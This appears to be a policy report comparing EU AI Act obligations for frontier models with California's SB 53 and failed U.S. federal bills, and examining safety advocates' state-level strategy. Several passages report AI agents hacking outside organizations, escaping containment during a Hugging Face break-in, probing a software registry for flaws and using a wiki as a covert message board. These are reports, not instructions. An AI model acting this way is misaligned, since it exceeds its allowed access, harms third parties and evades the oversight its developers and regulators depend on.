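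Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This power addresses one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that small models might be as dangerous as large ones.

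As of May 2026, CSIS counted around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, in addition to the three above 10^26. All of them would fall into the EU's top tier because of its lower threshold, while SB 53 would cover only those three.

### What developers of the riskiest models must do

Articles 52 and 55 add five duties for a model with systemic risk. The developer must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets the threshold or will meet it;
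- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to notify gives the Commission the kind of early warning that American officials lost when Trump revoked Biden's order. The duty to evaluate goes further than that order, because *Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, makes testing compulsory.

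The duty to mitigate risk is closer to SB 1047's "reasonable care" than to anything in SB 53, because a developer can breach it by doing too little, even if it does everything it promised. But the Act does not specify how much risk is too much. It also omits some of what SB 1047 would have required, such as the ability to shut a model down and duties on the operators of computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

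### The Code of Practice

Because the Act's duties are general, the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. It came out in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework stating in advance how much risk it will accept. For each model, it must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company may not release the model. The company must also send the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the EU market.

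This resembles SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, except that the company sets its own criteria. The AI Office can challenge those criteria, but a developer with a high tolerance for risk starts in a stronger position than it would have in a California court.

The Code also requires outside evaluators, which the Act does not. According to CSIS, a company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find suitable experts. Industry objected that even with these exceptions the requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework."

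Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers have the same duties whether or not they sign. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they can show compliance through the Code or through "alternative adequate means." A company that refuses to sign must therefore persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. Signing gives a company a more predictable way to show compliance, and the Commission must take its commitments into account when setting a fine.

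Most of the large American developers were on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, but refusing did not exempt it from Article 55.

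### Fines and other powers

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission could not punish breaches during the first year. Instead, the AI Office held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which it still treats as its first choice.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled. No official has comparable powers under SB 53.

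The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order. It must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

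The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act in the summer of 2026, left these duties largely unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's updated text shows no changes to Article 53 or to the fines, and enforcement against model developers began on schedule.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

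Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Many of the requests had little to do with catastrophic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. Others had not, because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

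The Commission became more forceful as more incidents came to light. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency had meanwhile gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for testing.

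In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In its first round of requests, the office asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. At about the same time, California was trying to get similar answers from OpenAI by subpoena.

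OpenAI's reporting shows that the scope of the incident duty is still unclear. The company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but it filed no report about an episode in May in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed the episode in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* inferred that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, and noted that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be.

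Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had filed a report, while Euractiv says the company had not.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. By early December the Office had announced no fine, restriction or recall over the incidents.

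### The same model in Brussels and Sacramento

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in both California and the EU. It has signed the whole Code. Its main duties compare as follows:

| | Brussels | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of training | Must notify the Commission | None |
| Testing | Must evaluate the model | Must explain how it assesses risk, and do what it described |
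| Reducing risk | Must mitigate systemic risks | Must follow its own framework |
| Outside evaluators | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Must disclose how far it used them |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; the public may get a summary | Must publish it, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
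| Cybersecurity | Must protect the model adequately | Must describe how it secures unreleased weights, and do so |
| Model used only internally | Disputed | Covered |
| Maximum fine | $600 million | $1 million per violation |

EU rules are stricter on most of these points. For example, the Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, while SB 53 requires a report of such a breach only if someone dies or is hurt. If the model had been trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, it would have triggered no duties in California, but nearly all the EU duties listed would still apply.

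California requires more public disclosure. The Code requires a company to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, while SB 53 requires it to publish the framework itself. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because it could read the document, which European rules alone might not have made public.

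### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53's rules on frameworks and internal-use summaries clearly cover a frontier model that only the developer's staff use. Whether the EU AI Act covers such a model is much less clear, because the Act regulates products. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. Lawyers told Constantin that, because of this exemption, the Act does not cover testing. The Commission disagrees, and told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement."

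The Commission has a good argument when a company later sells the model in Europe, since Article 55 expressly includes risks that arise from development. The argument is much weaker for a model the company never intends to sell there, though an explanatory passage in the Act suggests that internal use can count if it is essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial chatbot might qualify, but no court has ruled on this.

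The Hugging Face break-in involved GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had scheduled for general release that month, and a more capable unreleased model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting it if only unreleased models had escaped.

### Do the European rules change conduct in America?

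A developer usually sells the same model in Europe and the United States, so an evaluation or safeguard prepared for EU regulators can protect Americans too. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, and there would be no reason to leave known security holes in the American version. OpenAI's request in 2025 that California accept compliance with European rules suggests that it already expected to meet them. Congress cannot preempt the EU AI Act, so these duties would survive a federal ban on state AI laws.

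Published frameworks offer some support for this. According to CSIS, University of Oxford researchers compared several companies' frameworks with the Code in 2025 and found a great deal of alignment. In July 2025, the Code listed harmful manipulation, which no American state law on frontier models covers, among its four risks. Google DeepMind added it to its own framework that September.

But alignment with the Code does not show who influenced whom. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the Act was final, and the Code's drafters borrowed from frameworks like these. Google DeepMind attributed its change to its own research. Although drafts of the Code were already public in April 2025, OpenAI had moved in the other direction that month by dropping persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

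CSIS therefore argues that European and American rules evolved together, rather than through a "Brussels effect" in which companies adopt European rules worldwide. Biden's order set a compute threshold before the EU chose one, and some of the same people were involved in both European and American efforts. Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 before he helped to write the Code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the Code and Newsom's expert report. This shared development seems to explain the similarity of the texts better than a Brussels effect does. The Act's distinct contribution is more likely to come from enforcement, which has barely begun. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face is the clearest example so far of a European duty producing something that California's law did not.

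EU enforcement could also offer Americans only limited protection. A recall would remove a model only from the EU market, and the company could go on selling it in the United States. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that developers can also say they have shut down one model and are using a different one, which does little to prevent the next incident.

A developer can also launch in the United States first. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Google released its Bard chatbot there months late in 2023 because of privacy questions. Neither decision was about catastrophic risk, but the same tactic would weaken the Code, because a company has to send the AI Office its report before the European release, and Americans might have been using the model for months by then.

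The American government has put pressure on the EU as well. Vice President Vance criticized European technology rules in Paris in February 2025, and that August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Washington can also cut off the supply of models. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos and Fable in June 2026, Europeans lost access to both, and the AI Office had no say in the decision.

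Finally, the Act was written to protect the EU, not Americans. It defines systemic risk by a model's impact on the EU market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, and requires developers to mitigate risks "at Union level." Anyone, apparently including an American, may complain to the AI Office, but no American official can enforce the Act or demand the confidential reports that companies file under it. If a model endangered a water system in Ohio but nothing in Europe, the Commission might have no grounds to act.

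## Why Congress has passed no frontier AI law

Congress had enacted no statute on frontier safety by early December 2026, although one could cover dangers to Americans that the EU's rules do not. Some members want national rules for frontier developers, while others want to stop states from writing their own. These efforts began separately, but by 2026 the leading bills combined them, and members who liked one part often disliked the other.

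Congress has passed little AI law of any kind. In May 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Members had introduced dozens of other AI bills by September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that none of the safety bills had enough support to pass.

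### Three attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions in such a bill that affect the budget only incidentally. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal grants for AI and broadband.

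This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Opponents warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program as well as of the $500 million in new AI money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a milder version with Cruz. Andrews' *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* explains that it would have lasted five years and exempted laws on matters such as children's safety and people's likenesses. Advocacy groups found what they called a loophole in the exemptions, and Blackburn withdrew, calling the language "not acceptable" in a statement quoted by CFO Dive.

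On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, a margin that exaggerates how unpopular it was. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025), so even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he had lost. The night before, at least four Republicans were on record against the ban, which was enough to defeat it because Republicans held 53 seats and would have had at most 49 votes.

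Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws, this time hoping to attach a ban to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Newsom had already signed SB 53, so a ban could have blocked an existing frontier statute. The many opponents included the 36 attorneys general who wrote to Congress that month. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition that included child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders.

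President Trump signed his order on state AI laws on 11 December, about a week after Scalise gave up. It set several federal bodies to work:

- The Attorney General was to form an AI Litigation Task Force to sue over state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some leftover broadband money from the states that had them.
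- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, were to look at federal standards that might displace state ones.
- White House advisers were to recommend a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

In the order, the administration acknowledged that it "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard (quoted in Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). The White House published its recommendations for that standard in March 2026.

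Neither the task force nor any company is known to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. The developer xAI sued California in December 2025, but over AB 2013, a law on disclosing training data. One likely reason is that the New York and Illinois laws place no duties on developers until 2027, which makes it hard to show an injury. SB 53 mostly requires documents that large developers already produced.

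Congress's failure to pass a frontier AI law has also made the state laws harder for the task force to challenge, because there is no federal frontier statute that could preempt them. Government lawyers could argue instead that California is unconstitutionally burdening interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win by upholding California's rules on pork from other states.

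### Attempts to write national rules

Senators were proposing federal rules for frontier models well before anyone tried to ban state rules. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework that included licenses for developers of the most sophisticated models (Office of Senator Blumenthal). In 2024 two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks (Office of Senator Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). A bill from the same Congress, S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office (GovInfo).

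None of these became law, nor did much weaker bills. The Future of AI Innovation Act would only have given the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in statute. It had support from both parties and from industry, but Cruz and a few other Republicans kept it out of must-pass legislation, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). Cruz saw it as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach.

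Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a narrower bill. It would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems and evaluate risks such as loss of control, and would require developers to take part before deploying their models. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it." A year later, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

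The Great American AI Act was the first bipartisan bill to combine national duties for frontier developers with a ban on state ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft in June 2026. It would have made large developers publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would have banned state laws on model development for three years but let states regulate how people use models. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," according to a document from Trahan's office reported by Roll Call (2026).

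Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That is fast for Congress, as the LessWrong commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* observes. The bill uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and divides developers into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tier below. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes them as follows:

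| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed outside body |

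The outside body would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. This review would go further than the Illinois audit.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day. Developers would also have to report a loss of control. The summary does not limit this to cases in which someone is hurt, so the requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

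In return, states could no longer impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. They would keep their general laws, such as the ones California is using against OpenAI, and state attorneys general could help enforce the federal act. Roll Call reported in September that the preemption would last three years, as in the June draft, but the summary includes no time limit. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since.

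Meanwhile, Cruz was negotiating a Senate bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the talks gained urgency in September, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. The draft's duty of care would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. A company could have gone to federal court to challenge an order blocking its model. Stan reported that the senators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

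*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said this was the only bill with a chance before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it within days. Less than three weeks later, the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress in January.

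Other members wanted stronger measures. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Sanders planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

In November Trahan made a new proposal, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy made another. Both would set a federal minimum and let states keep stronger laws, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. Trahan's position had changed considerably in four months.

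### Explanations for the failure

The dispute over preemption has cost these bills votes in both parties. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. The Texas conservative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* calls preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal division on technology, because many Republican-led states have their own rules to protect. But without preemption, many companies and Republican leaders would lose their main reason to accept federal duties.

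Preemption cannot fully explain the lack of a law, because Congress also failed to pass frontier rules in 2023 and 2024, when nobody was seriously trying to override the states. Ordinary party and committee rivalries also got in the way. The main bills would put three different departments in charge (Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security), each overseen by a different set of committees. Cantwell was not part of the Senate negotiations, although her committee would have had to approve the result. In July 2026 Cruz postponed a committee session on AI to focus on child safety. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* describes him as waiting for the administration to approve a larger technology package. These obstacles slow most legislation, but Congress can overcome them when its leaders and the President want a bill.

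By the autumn of 2026, the largest developers were no longer simply against regulation. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, and Anthropic had asked for a legal process to block unsafe releases. But they had strong views on the details. In October, Punchbowl reported that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had nearly agreed on a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic reportedly wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. This account is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, objections from one company that favored regulation were enough to delay the most promising bill.

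Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a simpler reason, that a new law was unnecessary. In September Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies." Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. ML Strategies notes that federal agencies had been making a similar argument about existing law.

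The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic showed that the government has strong powers, as Trump said, but the letter affected one company for 18 days. No existing federal law regularly requires developers to test models, report incidents or limit catastrophic risk, so officials depend on companies to volunteer information or on journalists to uncover it.

Trump's opposition probably best explains why Congress failed to pass a law in the autumn of 2026. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that the incidents that summer had made members of both parties more willing to regulate. On 16 September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, urged their leaders to act before "true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). But Republican leaders controlled which bills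 came to a vote, and they had little reason to spend time before an election on a bill that their own President was mocking.

### Did the threats to state law delay a federal one?

People who wanted to override state laws usually said the country needed one national standard, but their campaign may have made that standard harder to get.

Transformer points out that Scalise and Cruz twice sought preemption in 2025 without offering a meaningful federal standard. Much of Congress's attention to AI that year went to whether to stop states from regulating it, and the two attempts united groups that agreed on little else. Obernolte and Trahan proposed real duties in June 2026, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. Preemption also put off some people one would expect to support federal rules on catastrophic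 risk. Roll Call reported in September that it had made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and certain Democrats.

There is also evidence against this theory. The reported disputes in the Senate talks were about testing, disclosure and the Commerce Department's powers, although the draft would also have overridden state laws. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill stalled even though it was not built around preemption. No bill is known to have had the votes to pass and then lost them when someone added a ban on state laws.

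The failed bans may have helped produce the FRONTIER Act. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, written during the fight over the defense bill, predicted that supporters of preemption would have to combine it with substantive federal policy to have a realistic chance. Obernolte and Trahan did this seven months later. Without the state laws and the industry's wish to replace them, Republicans would have had less reason to offer federal audits and emergency powers.

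Preemption probably drove away some of the House bill's natural supporters, and the 2025 attempts to pass it took up time and reduced trust. It is much less clear that Congress would have passed a frontier AI law by now without the preemption dispute, given its record before 2025 and Trump's attitude in 2026.

### The new Congress in January 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 elections, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). Unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it.

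The new majority will decide which bills get hearings and votes, and Cruz will lose his chairmanship. Several senior Democrats told Courier Newsroom in late 2025 that they planned to prioritize a national AI standard in their first year back in power. Senate Democrats were already discussing how to act quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, asking them to have a plan on "day one" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for outside evaluation of models and for rules to hold companies accountable, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

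Democrats will find it easier to investigate companies than to pass laws. House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power before the election, and Hickenlooper proposed one for the Senate. A subpoena could get the records OpenAI has withheld from members of Congress. But LaCasse reports that Democrats on existing committees may resist giving up their authority over AI.

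Congress is now very unlikely to ban state laws without also imposing federal duties. Democrats are more likely to favor a federal law that preserves stronger state ones, as Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* predicted in April. That would end the threat to SB 53, but companies would have less reason to support the federal law, since they would still have to comply with each state's rules.

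Senate Democrats will also need Republican votes. Hickenlooper expected his party to hold as many as 56 seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 Senate votes, including at least 11 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House.

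## Safety advocates' turn to state legislatures

Congress's failure to act left room for state laws on catastrophic risk, and a few small advocacy groups did much of the work of writing those laws and getting them passed. In California and New York, legislators seem to have started first and the groups joined them. By January 2026, two of the groups were promoting similar bills in several states at once, which looks much more like a strategy.

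### Venue shopping

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied "venue shopping," in which groups take an issue to whichever body is most likely to act on it. According to *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney 2011), this usually starts when a small circle of officials and interest groups controls policy on an issue, often by presenting it as too technical for anyone else. Groups outside the circle first try to persuade those inside it. If that fails, they look for a friendlier audience elsewhere, such as a court, a legislative committee or another level of government.

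A success in one venue can change policy nationally. Baumgartner and Jones give two American examples of ideas that others copied. States led the way on welfare reform, and Mississippi's attorney general promoted the legal theories behind a settlement that cost the tobacco industry hundreds of billions of dollars.

The term "venue shopping" implies a choice. In a 1991 article that Hudson quotes in *Agenda entrance*, Baumgartner and Jones attribute it to "strategically-minded political actors." A group that helps a state senator because he asked hasn't shopped for a venue in this sense, even if it would have chosen the state legislature anyway.

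### The groups behind the bills

In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, and its "sponsors" are outside groups that help write it and campaign for it. Three groups sponsored SB 1047, and two of them later sponsored SB 53 with a newcomer, the Secure AI Project.

| Group | Work on state bills | Background and money |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Co-sponsored SB 1047 | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded |
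| Encode (formerly Encode Justice) | Co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53; supported New York's RAISE Act; lobbied in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah | Youth group founded in 2020; mainly funded by Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies as of 2023 |
| Economic Security California Action | Co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 | Progressive group that works on economic policy |
| Secure AI Project | Co-sponsored SB 53; lobbied in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah | Does not disclose its donors |

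Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It had given the Center for AI Safety nearly $10 million by the time Wiener turned to the group, according to Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article hostile to the bill. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy.

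The sponsors of SB 1047 wanted it for different reasons, according to their statements in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Center for AI Safety quoted a 2023 letter on the risk of human extinction, signed by hundreds of experts and executives. Encode stressed testing and security for the largest models. Economic Security California Action was mostly worried about competition, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models.

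The committee's analysis lists 41 supporters in April 2024, including the sponsors. Many were AI safety research groups, student groups or startups, and the only union body represented iron workers. Larger unions joined later, including SEIU and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. All nine listed opponents were business or trade groups.

Encode also supported New York's RAISE Act, as did the Tech Oversight Project (2025) and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In Illinois the most prominent outside supporters were two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

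### Why advocates work in the states

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund made the case for state work on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024. He had spent a year working in the US Senate and would have preferred a federal law, but didn't expect one soon. He had found "a lot more opportunity to move policy" at the state level, and he thought people worried about AI underrated state work.

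Calvin thought California's power came more from the size of its market than from having the developers on its territory. A state can set rules for products sold there, and companies prefer to sell the same product everywhere, so New York, Texas or Florida could have a similar effect. Montana would have less leverage, because a company could more easily stop selling there. Location matters for some provisions, such as whistleblower protections, which cover only employees who work in California.

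Calvin also expected a statute to last longer than Biden's executive order, which a new administration or a court might end. Trump soon revoked the order.

States also appeal to safety advocates because they can copy one another's laws. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast interview, Wiener said that 50 different sets of rules would not be ideal and that states should collaborate to keep their laws consistent. He was already working with legislators in New York. According to Calvin, SB 1047's opponents aimed in part to "slam the door shut" before other states followed.

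By 2026 OpenAI had adopted a version of this strategy, though in 2024 it had told California to leave catastrophic risks to Washington. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis of a national standard built through "reverse federalism," and warns of "policy creep" if other states add more requirements. Unlike the advocates, who would like states to improve on the existing text, the company wants them to copy it.

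State laws also give advocates leverage in Congress. In 2024 Calvin said it would be "great" if Congress replaced California's law with a uniform national one. The groups have since become more careful about the terms they would accept. On 16 September 2026 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security Project Action signed a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). It asks for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and a continued right for states to set stricter rules. The signatories did not want Congress to trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards."

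These groups also kept working in Washington. The policy priorities on the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's website are mostly federal matters, such as chip manufacturing and international cooperation. Encode works with politicians of both parties at every level of government. The groups' state work has produced statutes, while their best-known success in Congress was helping to stop it from overriding those statutes.

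### Who moved first?

The best evidence that the groups chose the states would be memos or grant proposals from 2023 in which they compared Sacramento with Congress. Without such documents, the next best evidence is the order of events. If the groups chose the states, they should have had a plan before they found a legislator to work with, rather than getting involved after legislators had already begun to act for their own reasons.

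The safety advocates who approached California state senator Scott Wiener were hardly making a calculated choice of venue. Wiener recalled that people he knew at AI labs and startups invited him to a series of dinners and salons, where they worried that the public was relying on companies' non-binding pledges. He represents San Francisco, so some of them were probably talking to their own senator. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account from the bill's supporters, adds that someone once asked the author's ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to Wiener. She had not known until then that states had senators, and she worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office.

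In September 2023 Wiener published SB 294, an outline described in his office's release *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The outline already contained most of the main elements of SB 1047: a trigger based on computing power, safety testing, liability, audits, customer checks by cloud companies and a public computing cluster. The release lists no sponsors. Calvin said that Wiener contacted the three groups after publishing the outline and that they added technical detail. They are listed as sponsors in the release from Wiener's office that introduced SB 1047 the following year.

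Pirate Wires claims the Center for AI Safety drafted SB 1047 "in all but name." Yet the same article quotes Calvin as saying the center set up its Action Fund after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for help with policy. If so, a legislator's interest helped create the lobbying group.

Calvin and Wiener both had reason to play down the groups' influence, since critics were accusing Wiener of working in secret with one side. But the dated outline supports their account of who designed the bill's basic structure. It also casts some doubt on Astral Codex Ten's claim that Economic Security came up with the public computing cluster and got it into the bill through a deal, because the cluster was in the outline before the group became a sponsor. The group could still have suggested it earlier.

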